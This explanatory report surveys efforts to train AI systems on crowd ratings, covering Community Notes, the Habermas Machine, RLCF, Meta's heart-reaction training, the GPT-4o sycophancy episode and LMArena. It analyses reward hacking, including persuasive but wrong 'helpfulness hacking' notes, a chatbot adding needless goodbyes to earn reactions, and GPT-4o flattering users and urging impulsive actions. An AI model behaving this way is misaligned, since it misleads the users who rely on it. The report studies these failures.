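Experts should judge each item without seeing the crowd's label. *CommunityFact* (2026), a benchmark for misinformation detection, lacks this safeguard. It labels claims as true or false according to helpful Community Notes, and human checkers then review the labels. Their instructions include the line "Do not use outside knowledge to override the Community Note," so they can catch a label that misreports a note but not a note that is wrong.

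They should also answer several narrow questions instead of giving one overall grade. The evaluation form in *GitSearch* (2026), which describes a system for writing notes, is a useful example. It has separate questions on whether the information in a note is correct and whether the sources exist, are reliable and directly support the note. Other questions cover relevance and completeness, and helpfulness has its own score from 1 to 5. These separate answers let a developer see whether a high crowd rating goes with accuracy or only with helpfulness. If the label is meant to apply to the post, the form also needs a question about whether the post's main claim is false.

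One expert per item is not enough. Allen's three fact-checkers gave three different verdicts on 8.7% of articles. The average scores of a second panel, of four journalists, correlated at 0.81 with those of the first, so panels are much steadier than individuals. Scientific claims need subject specialists, and political ones need experts whom both sides could accept. Items on which the experts still disagree after independent research should go into a separate group, because labeling them true or false would count the crowd as wrong when no clear answer exists.

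The developer can then calculate error rates, correcting for how the sample was drawn. Suppose experts examine 200 notes from each Community Notes category and find that 190 of the helpful notes are accurate, along with 100 of those rated not helpful and 140 of the undecided ones. The helpful label is right 95% of the time. In the raw sample, 190 of the 430 accurate notes, or 44%, have that label. But undecided notes are far more common on X than in the sample. Weighted by their real shares, the proportion of accurate notes that the system marks as helpful is:

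(0.079 × 0.95) / (0.079 × 0.95 + 0.040 × 0.50 + 0.881 × 0.70) ≈ 11%

These counts are invented, but they show that a label can be highly reliable when it appears and still miss nearly nine out of ten accurate notes. Such a label might be good enough for choosing positive examples but useless for choosing negative ones.

Labels can be accurate overall but unreliable on one subject. If the 200 helpful notes include only 20 about elections and all 20 are accurate, the true error rate for election notes could still be as high as 14%. A developer should either check a larger sample of election notes or leave election claims out of the training data. Scoring each expert against the rest of the panel, as Godel's team did, also helps show how much agreement is realistic.

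Developers should keep the expert sample out of training and not use it repeatedly to choose between scoring rules, since a rule can win by luck on a few hundred items. They also need a fresh sample whenever the raters, the algorithm or the subjects change. On X, the notes are changing quickly too. By June 2026, a single AI system built by X's own team was writing 52% of the notes that X displayed, so an accuracy figure from 2023 describes notes that were mostly written by others.

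## Training on agreement across viewpoints

A developer can have a model write several drafts, use ratings from people who disagree to predict how different people would rate each one, and publish the best. Alternatively, the developer can use the ratings to train the model to write such drafts without this selection step. Most published experiments test the first method, but the main proposal for AI development is the second.

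### Writing a statement for a group

The work began at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues tried to get a language model to write short political statements that a whole group could accept (*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, 2022). They recruited people in Britain, divided them into groups of four or five, and asked them questions such as whether to lower the speed limit or renationalise the railways.

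Each member wrote a paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used the question and all the opinions to write 16 drafts of a joint statement. The team had already trained it on earlier drafts that participants considered well written. They ignored how many people agreed with those drafts so that the new ones would take a variety of positions.

A reward model then took one member's opinion and one draft at a time and predicted how much that member would agree with the draft. Five members and 16 drafts require 80 predictions. Finally, a welfare function converted the members' scores for each draft into one score for the group, and the draft with the highest group score won. The team used a family of these functions:

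group score = [(u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the members' predicted levels of agreement, and α sets how heavily the formula penalises inequality between them. If α is 0, the group score is the average of these levels. As α approaches 1, the group score approaches the nth root of their product, which ranks drafts in the same order as the product itself. Polis multiplies approval rates in the same way. As α grows without limit, the group score approaches the lowest level in the group, which Konya's team used as its rule on Remesh.

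Suppose the model predicts that four people would rate one draft 7, 7, 7 and 1 out of 7, and that all four would rate another draft 5. The first draft has the higher average, 5.5 against 5. The second wins under the other two rules, because the fourth root of the product of its ratings is 5, against 4.3 for the first, and its lowest rating is 5, against 1.

Groups preferred the system's statements to those of an untrained Chinchilla more than 70% of the time. Individuals also preferred their favourite statement to the best opinion from another member 65% of the time, but this was an easy comparison because those opinions weren't written to win the others over. Comparing the full system with the same writing model without the selection step is more useful. On questions that divided a group, the full system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with in 40.8% of rounds,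 compared with 31.9% without selection.

Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the statements reflected the particular group's opinions or were merely agreeable. For some statements, they secretly left out one or two of the five opinions. People whose opinions were left out rated their agreement 0.47 points lower on the seven-point scale than people whose opinions were included (margin of error 0.21 to 0.73). Both sets of people rated the writing quality similarly, so the excluded members were objecting to the content. The gap is still modest, and much of a statement's appeal may have come from points that almost anyone would accept, or from the opinions of other members with similar views.

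The choice among the three welfare functions made no measurable difference. Statements chosen for the highest minimum did not please the least satisfied member any more than statements chosen for the highest average. The team suspected that choosing by the average had already raised the lowest ratings. The 16 drafts may also have been too similar for the three functions to produce different winners.

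The reward model's training may have contributed too. The team converted participants' ratings into pairs that recorded which of two statements the same person preferred. Training on these pairs depends only on the differences between each person's scores, so a model that added 3 to all of one member's scores would fit the data equally well. The shift wouldn't change which draft has the highest average, but it could change which member appears least satisfied, and therefore which draft wins under the minimum rule.

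### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a successor, the Habermas Machine, on 5,734 people in Britain. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

The new system replaces the welfare function with a simulated election. It turns each member's predicted scores into a ranking of the drafts and merges the rankings with the Schulze method. Like ranked pairs, this method picks any draft that beats every other draft head to head. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain that welfare functions assume the strength of different people's feelings can be compared, and may reward people who exaggerate. Merging rankings doesn't require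 that assumption. The Schulze method also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model writes all the drafts.

However, this election counts every member equally, so it is not a form of bridging. If three of five members prefer one draft to all the others, that draft wins whatever the other two think.

The minority gained influence in a second round, in which members privately criticised the winning statement and the machine wrote revised drafts in response. On average, 29% of a group's members held the minority view. The team used software to place each text on a scale from agreement to disagreement with the question, and estimated that minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. These weights are approximate, since the software's placement of people's written opinions correlated at only 0.64 with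 the positions they reported. Participants chose the revised statement over the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. In a separate experiment, participants preferred revisions that took account of their criticisms to revisions that did not.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators. They gave that role to one member of each of 75 groups and promised each mediator a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants ranked the machine's statement higher 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but were not professionals, so this is weak evidence about how the machine compares with skilled negotiators. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but detected no difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

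Groups were also less divided afterwards. The larger side's lead over the smaller side on a question grew by about eight percentage points, while only reading one another's opinions had no such effect. Views converged to a similar extent in the rounds that human mediators won, so mediation in general may explain the change.

As in the 2022 study, much of the approval that statements received came from how they were selected. When the team removed parts of the system, they found that the predicted rankings and the simulated election contributed most to that approval.

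The main findings held in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, although the same team ran the assembly. Critics have mostly questioned the project's aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus, and Palomo Hernández's argument that the choices of target, training data and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation, which are missing from private exchanges with a machine.

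Tessler and colleagues point out that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as the outcome of a fair process without sharing every view in it. This is useful for a group that wants to understand itself, but it makes endorsement harder to use as a training label, because a developer can't tell whether someone agreed with the content or just thought the summary was fair. The machine also doesn't check facts, so a badly informed group may get a badly informed statement.

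### Simulating a jury of raters

In *Supernotes*, De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) applied a similar method to factual corrections. At the time, 91% of the X posts with proposed notes had none that won enough support to appear. Some of the unsuccessful notes stated useful facts in a partisan tone, and others gave only part of the context. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, combine the existing notes on a post into 100 drafts. They then used public Community Notes data to predict which draft people on both sides would find helpful.

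A neural network first predicts how an individual rater would judge the draft. It takes in the post, the draft and two numbers for the rater, the rater factor and the rater intercept, and returns the probability of each possible rating: helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. De's team trained and tested the network on 2.1 million real ratings.

For each draft, the software picks a random jury of past raters and draws a rating for each rater from that rater's predicted probabilities. If a rater has a 60% chance of choosing "helpful", the software records "helpful" about 60% of the time. Always recording the most likely rating would make notes look more popular than they are. The software then fits a line through the simulated ratings, as X does with real ones, and takes the note intercept as the draft's score.

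The team tested the method on notes held out of training. The simulated jury's top note for a post matched real raters' top note 70% of the time, nearly twice the rate for random guesses. On posts with more than three notes, the two matched 49% of the time.

De and colleagues recruited 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, who preferred the chosen draft to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. In a second test, 20 people compared the chosen draft with a random one of the model's drafts for the same post, and preferred the chosen draft 61.5% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these percentages correspond to score gaps of 1.11 and 0.47. By this rough measure, the simulated jury accounts for about two-fifths of the improvement over existing notes, and combining those notes accounts for the rest.

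The predicted scores may also have been too high. The team used only posts for which the simulated jury gave the chosen draft a score above 0.40, X's threshold for display. When real participants rated the drafts, they averaged 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the best existing notes. Each draft had only about five ratings, so the penalty for sparse ratings probably explains some of the shortfall.

Searching through many drafts can also inflate the winning score. Suppose 100 drafts should all score 0.30, and the simulated jury's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 100 predictions will be about 0.43 on average, because the search picks the draft with the largest upward error. Reinforcement learning can search for such errors much more extensively than picking from 100 drafts does.

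### Using the predicted score as a reward

Li, De, Baxter, Bakker and colleagues proposed RLCF in 2025. Their design uses a reward model like the one in Supernotes to predict how several types of user would rate a note. Software combines these predictions into an expected note intercept, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write notes with higher expected intercepts. The paper presents the idea and a research agenda but does not test the design.

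The choice of reward matters when one group is larger than the other. In the earlier example, 80 raters in group A and 20 in group B judged three answers. A reward equal to average approval would favour answer 1, which most of group B rejected. Using the expected note intercept as the reward would instead favour answer 2, which a majority of each group approved of.

A simpler design would train the reward model to predict a note's final score directly, but predicting individual ratings has some advantages. There are many more ratings than notes, and a developer can change the rule for combining ratings without training a new reward model. The simulated jury can also be the same size for every note, so a note under an obscure post doesn't score poorly just because few people saw it. However, the training ratings still come from people who chose to rate, and a larger simulated jury can't correct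 for that.

### How a model could exploit the reward

Li and colleagues warn that a model might learn to write notes that are persuasive and well presented but wrong, a problem they call "helpfulness hacking". They expect the danger to grow as models get better at assembling evidence for almost any claim.

Whether this happens depends on how many raters notice mistakes. Suppose a polished note misreports its source. On each side, 10% of raters spot the error and give the note 0, while the other 90% give it 0.9, for an average of 0.81. An accurate but clumsy note that everyone rates 0.75 gets a lower reward, so training favours the inaccurate one. Bridging doesn't correct this, because raters on both sides missed the error at the same rate.

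They also expect notes to converge on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, a weakness of bridging that Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge. For example, if a note that plainly calls a politician's claim false scores 0.70 and a vaguer one scores 0.72, training on the score would favor the vaguer note.

A gap of 0.02 looks harmless, but training can greatly enlarge its effect. In standard RLHF, β is the strength of the penalty on drifting from the earlier model. If training runs until it reaches the best balance between reward and penalty, it multiplies the odds of one answer over another by:

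e^(difference in reward / β)

If the model originally wrote vague and plain notes equally often and β is 0.1, the odds of a vague note become e^0.2, or 1.22 to 1, so 55% of its notes are vague. With β at 0.005, the odds are 55 to 1, and 98% are vague. A stronger penalty preserves more variety but limits how much the model can improve.

Li's team suggests giving extra reward to notes with a new style or line of research, and training the model on examples that people wrote. However, a model rewarded for novelty could learn to write notes that are unusual but no more useful. To improve accuracy, they suggest that one AI system criticise a note while another defends it, and a human rater judges the argument. This might help raters find errors, provided that the better debater is usually the one telling the truth.

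Even an honest model could overload the system. AI can write notes far faster than volunteers can rate them, and the more notes there are, the fewer ratings each one gets. The team also worries that people will stop writing notes if AI notes dominate, and that some may stop rating them too.

### X's Community Writer

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025, with limits that address some of these concerns. According to Miller and colleagues, the number of notes a program may write each day depends on its hit rate. This is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, divided by its total number of notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Operators therefore have a reason to tune their programs towards cross-viewpoint approval, even if they never retrain a model.

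X's own Community Writer, the largest of these programs, wrote 52% of displayed notes in June 2026. It wrote 41% of all proposed notes that month, and its notes received 22% of ratings. It had nearly four times as many displayed notes per rating as all other writers combined, human and AI.

It is also the working system most similar to RLCF. One of its two writing models, CN Grok, is a version of X's Grok model trained further on Community Notes data about what people had found helpful. The other, Grok 4.20, is an ordinary version with longer instructions. Both can search the web and X, and each writes up to three drafts. A small classifier, which X trained on past ratings and the reasons raters gave, chooses the best draft from each model.

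Several filters then screen each draft before it is submitted. One, the Helpfulness Rejector, is another specially trained Grok that predicts whether raters will find a note helpful enough to display. Another compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. A third uses screenshots to check the sources of notes on posts with images or video.

The filters discard most of what the models write. In June 2026, X's largest feed of candidate posts for AI writers contained 682,889 posts. The Notable Post Model, which screens posts by their chance of getting a displayed note, let through 116,649. The writing models drafted notes for 76,787 posts, and the Community Writer submitted notes on 8,981. X displayed notes on 946 of those.

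Once a note is public, another model checks its ratings every minute. It counts helpful and unhelpful ratings from people with negative, neutral and positive rater factors, and predicts whether the note will ever qualify for display. If that seems unlikely, the Community Writer deletes the note, usually after at least five ratings but sometimes after three or four.

All this selection makes it difficult to tell whether training on ratings improved the writing. The Community Writer may use few ratings because CN Grok writes better notes, or because other components choose promising posts, discard weak drafts and delete failures early. The paper and its appendices contain no comparison that isolates the gain from CN Grok's extra training. The system submitted a Grok 4.20 note alongside the CN Grok note on a random 10% of eligible posts, but Miller and colleagues don't report how the two compared.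 Even that comparison would combine the effects of training and different instructions, and would cover only posts where both notes had passed the filters.

The paper doesn't describe CN Grok's reward either, so it is unclear whether the training used an expected note intercept, as RLCF would. The paper reports displayed notes, views, speed and ratings for the Community Writer, but not the accuracy of its notes. A model that had learned to write persuasive errors could do well on all four measures.

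Early deletion may also distort the data for later models. The Community Writer deletes some notes before they have the ten or so ratings they need for display. Suppose it deletes 1,000 notes, 100 of which would eventually have been approved by both sides. If later models train on its records, all 1,000 will count as failures. The filter that compares drafts with recent failures already treats notes deleted because of their ratings as failures. Keeping a random sample of the notes marked for deletion would show how often the deletion model is wrong, and would take few extra ratings.

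On 42% of posts with a displayed note, only AI writers had proposed notes. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. Some people may instead have given up competing with a faster writer, a concern raised in the RLCF proposal, and a count of notes can't distinguish between the two explanations. People do still write notes, and on another 30% of posts with a displayed note, only humans had proposed any.

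Everyone who wrote the paper works for SpaceXAI, which runs X and develops Grok, so they are reporting on their own product. They have published the Community Writer's code and most of its instructions, and the program uses the same public interface and faces the same limits as outside programs. But X bars outsiders from using its interfaces or content to train a foundation or frontier model. Other developers can inspect the ratings and build note-writing programs, but they would need X's permission to repeat the most important step, training a large language model on the data.

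### A writer without training on ratings

Li and Bakker provide a useful baseline because their AI writer used standard models without extra training on Community Notes ratings. Grok-4-fast gathered evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. The researchers compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

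On average, AI notes received better ratings from left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters. The size of the advantage varied, however. Li and Bakker's main model estimates it, on X's rating scale from 0 to 1, as:

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

Here f is the rater factor, negative on the left and positive on the right. The AI notes' advantage over human notes is 0.10 for a centrist and for someone at −0.5, but only about 0.01 for someone at +0.5. It reaches zero at about +0.55 and −1.0, and human notes do better beyond those points. So although the AI notes won broad approval, their improvement over human notes came almost entirely from the left and centre.

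When the same rater judged an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71.0% of comparisons were ties. The AI note won 15.8% and the human note 13.2%. This advantage is small, but it is stronger evidence than a similar difference between two separate groups of raters would be.

X still displayed a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human ones. Timing explains at least part of this. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came before the AI notes. The median human note had 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note. AI notes scored slightly higher than human notes (0.21 versus 0.18) when the scores were recalculated from people who had rated every note on a post. The remaining difference in display rates could easily have been due to chance.

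This test shows that AI notes can win agreement across viewpoints, but it can't show that training on ratings works, because the system wasn't trained that way. If anything, it makes the case for RLCF harder to prove, because a specially trained model would have to beat both the average volunteer and a standard model with good instructions.

The reasons raters gave suggest what such training might change. On posts with both AI and human notes, raters credited the AI notes with good sources more often (58.2% against 51.2%) and called them argumentative or biased less often (15.4% against 22.3%). They called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often (24.0% and 22.6%), but were more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed, often because it had corrected a joke or an opinion. Training a model on these ratings would clearly discourage it from correcting jokes. How strongly the training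 rewarded accuracy would depend on how many raters check the sources.

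## Training on the votes and reactions of a broad public

A Community Note on X appears only after raters with differing viewpoints approve it. Most feedback AI companies collect doesn't require such agreement. A chatbot user taps a heart or a thumb under an answer, or picks the better of two, and the developer pools the results. These ratings cost little to collect, but they record what a person liked in the first few seconds after reading an answer.

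### Rewarding answers that users love

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to add a heart, called a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a language model to earn more of these reactions. They argued that paid annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of ordinary users.

They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were correlated with continued use. If the share of chatbot answers that a new user marked with a heart on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still using the chatbot in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are only correlations, and people who already like the chatbot may both leave more hearts and come back more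 often.

Users give a heart to only about one answer in 1,000, so the team over-represented answers with hearts in its training set, where they made up 100,000 of the million examples. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the chatbot's answer, and a label of 1 if the user left a heart or 0 if not. The team then trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 to predict the probability p of a heart. The training penalty was −ln(p) for an answer with a heart and −ln(1 − p) for an answer without one.

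InstructGPT's contractors compared several answers to the same prompt. Here the reward model is trained on one answer at a time, which makes it hard to separate hearts given for the answer from hearts given for the conversation as a whole. Han and colleagues tested the effect of using single answers by removing one answer from each pair in a public dataset and training a reward model on the rest. Its accuracy at picking the better of two answers fell by only 3%. That result somewhat overstates how well the method works, because a person had deliberately accepted or rejected every answer in that dataset. A 0 in the Love data usually means that the user did nothing, so a correct answer that earns no heart gets the same label as a wrong one.

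The reward model predicted Love reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests. But it was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, and it sometimes penalized appropriate refusals. Han and colleagues concluded that it was likely to be useful only for improving tone or style.

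They combined it with two reward models trained on annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A large Llama 3 model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training reinforced the one with the best score. They weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and trained three versions with different weights on Love. Then they randomly assigned the chatbot's users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

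| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million answers to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The smaller gain is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 19%, and is probably too narrow because it treats every prompt as independent, when one enthusiastic user may send dozens. The 28% gain is much harder to attribute to chance.

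Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but those percentages mean little because only the differences between such scores matter. If the helpfulness scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, a drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time. That is a real loss, though users would not notice it in every conversation. The paper somewhat overstates its results when it claims that training maintained helpfulness and safety, since violations also rose by more than a percentage point in both Love-trained versions.

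The most visible change was in the model's manner. It became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It also started saying goodbye. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data an answer containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to have one. The version with the highest Love weight sometimes answered gibberish with a farewell, then said farewell again on the next turn. Both Love-trained versions ended with a follow-up question about half as often as the original. The team had checked that the reward model didn't strongly favour long answers, but hadn't thought to check for goodbyes. Answer length hardly changed, which suggests developers can prevent a bias they know about in advance.

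The helpfulness reward might have discouraged needless goodbyes, but each reward model scored answers only to its own set of prompts, so goodbyes written in response to the Love prompts got no helpfulness score. Han and colleagues suggest requiring an answer to reach a minimum helpfulness score before its Love score counts, though they left this for future work. If one of four drafts is a warm goodbye to a confused user and another is a question about what the user meant, this rule would exclude the goodbye, however many hearts it might earn.

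### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. By Sunday the 27th it was clear that the updated model was flattering people. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

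The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, made changes to memory, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI initially thought that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

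A small change in weights can change which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while a model of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores them 0.4 and 0.8. If the ratings model gets 10% of the weight and the main signal gets the rest, the candid answer scores 0.58 and the flattering one 0.53. At 20% they tie at 0.56. At 30% the flattering answer scores 0.59 and the candid one 0.54, so reinforcement learning will push the AI model towards the flattering answer even though the main signal still scores the candid one higher.

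OpenAI's account doesn't give the actual weights or compare the update with the same update without the thumbs data, so it can't show how much of the flattery came from users' ratings. The Meta experiment is better evidence of cause, because its three versions differed only in the weight on reactions. But it measured cheerfulness and goodbyes, not whether the model agreed with people who were wrong.

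Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour looked good, and so did a live trial with a small number of users. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people use the product. This trial was therefore unlikely to expose a fault in the thumbs ratings, since a model trained to earn a thumbs-up should score well on them. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

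Afterwards the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when live trials look good. For some updates, it planned an extra trial phase with users who volunteer to give feedback.

OpenAI did not give up user ratings. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This would help when people come to regret having been flattered, but not when they never learn that the advice was bad or when the flattery is what keeps them coming back. Long-term measures are also harder to train on. Han and colleagues warn that signals such as whether a user returns are much harder to predict from individual answers than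 heart reactions are.

### Public votes between two models

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, collects comparisons instead of reactions. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which assumes that each model has a single level of skill. Beating a strong model raises a score more than beating a weak one, and two models can be ranked against each other even if no visitor has compared them directly. On the usual leaderboard scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their comparisons.

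Each vote is also a preference label. It is more informative than a heart because the visitor has seen two answers, and not voting doesn't count as disapproval. Hiding the names keeps brand loyalty from affecting the result. But visitors vote right after reading, usually without checking whether either answer is correct.

Length and presentation can therefore sway the vote. PRISM's paid raters gave longer answers higher scores, and there is no reason to expect unpaid visitors to be immune. If two models are equally good but one writes longer answers and wins 60% of votes for that reason, the formula gives it a lead of about 70 points. An analyst can correct for this by adding a term to the formula:

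P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + c × (length of A − length of B))

Both c and the scores s are fitted to the votes, so s estimates how the models would compare if their answers were equally long. Similar terms can adjust for headings, bullet points and bold type. The correction can go too far, because longer answers sometimes win by including more of what the visitor needed. It also works only for features that someone has thought to measure, and some, such as a confident tone, are harder to measure than length.

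Leaderboards have a further problem when companies choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million contests between 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that the Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it launched Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and the study found none from academic laboratories.

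Choosing the best of several scores gives a model an advantage through luck. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is no more than chance would produce, and one pair can't show how large the advantage usually is. If the margins are 95% intervals, the better of two identical copies will beat its true score by about six points on average, and the best of 27 by a little over 20. A model with a 20-point lead wins only 53% of the votes in a direct contest, but on a crowded leaderboard that lead can move it past several rivals.

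Larger gains require versions that really differ. Two variants of a bigger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models scored between them. The team also simulated the effect, but the paper gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

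The published score therefore no longer estimates how good a typical version is. The individual votes are unaffected, and a developer could still train on those for all 27 versions. A company that releases whichever version scored highest is also optimising for Arena visitors' taste, even if it never trains a reward model on their votes.

The prompts are also valuable, and companies receive very unequal amounts of them. A developer that runs its own model for the Arena can keep every prompt sent to it, while one whose model runs on someone else's servers may have to request access to a fifth of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30%. When the team trained models on a fixed amount of data and raised the Arena's share of it from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard,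 a test built from Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Other tasks improved little. The models in this experiment learned to imitate sample answers, so the results show the benefit of practising on visitors' questions but not of training on their votes.

Many of the researchers behind the study work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began it because they thought the Arena was showing their model to too few visitors. They disclose this and credit the organisers with building something useful. By their account, the organisers published a policy in December 2024 promising to treat models consistently. Yet in early 2025 the team found Google and OpenAI models in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the model from Reka, a small start-up, never exceeded 3.3%. They recommend publishing every score, including those from private tests, and limiting each company to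 perhaps three private versions at a time. A limit would reduce the advantage from luck, but publishing every score would help more because readers could see how many attempts a result took.

### Asking for rules instead of ratings

Votes and hearts don't show why people liked an answer. The developer can instead ask the public how a model should behave and train the model on their replies. Constitutional AI makes this practical because an AI model judges answers against a written list of principles, replacing many of the labels people would otherwise supply. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a legal analysis from 2026, argues that the public can understand and debate such a list much more easily than the "opaque choices by crowdworkers" behind ordinary RLHF.

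Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first reported an attempt to have the public supply the list of principles in October 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) later described it in full. According to *C3AI* (2025), members of the public proposed guidelines for an AI model's behaviour and voted on them. The team used the votes to select guidelines, grouped and rewrote them as principles, then trained a model on them and evaluated it. The selection favoured guidelines with support across opinion groups, as Polis's group-informed consensus does.

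*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the public's model performed at least as well as the standard one, but objects that the process amounts to majority rule. The objection would be stronger against a simple vote count, because requiring support in every opinion group gives a minority some protection if the software recognises it as a group.

A good result on general tests also doesn't prove that the model follows the public's principles. *C3AI* notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows individual principles in its constitution. The public also didn't write the final text, as Huang and colleagues credit four people with turning the statements into a constitution. Anyone who doubts their choices can compare the public constitution with Anthropic's original, but users can't check a reward model trained on hearts in this way.

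OpenAI sought the public's views on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, without asking people to read it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between five and 20 prompts on subjects without an obvious right answer. They ranked four answers to each prompt, explained their choices, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer. The sample excluded people who couldn't read English, and it may also have been biased towards optimists about AI. Some teams in an earlier programme found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how models behaved (OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*).

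A version of GPT-5 then used the Model Spec to rank the same answers, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model interpreted the Model Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec itself. Disagreements were most common on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

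OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. An AI model looked for patterns, drafted amendments, and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. Separately, a researcher read the responses and proposed amendments. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. Internal reviewers then decided which amendments to adopt.

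*OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (LLMBase, 2025), a news summary, reports that OpenAI accepted a clarification allowing political content written for a broad audience, rejected a request for more political content tailored to particular people, and postponed a request for erotica for consenting adults. The October 2025 Model Spec matches this account. It allows a persuasive speech for an election candidate but not a letter that exploits a named neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor (OpenAI, 2025).

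OpenAI had a reasonable argument for refusing the request for tailored political content. Participants judged one answer at a time, and one tailored message may look harmless, but the danger comes from millions of them. However, OpenAI did not ask participants about the final wording, so they had no chance to weigh that danger or reject the compromise. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves, but in this survey the public only gave advice and OpenAI made the decisions.

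### What written criteria add

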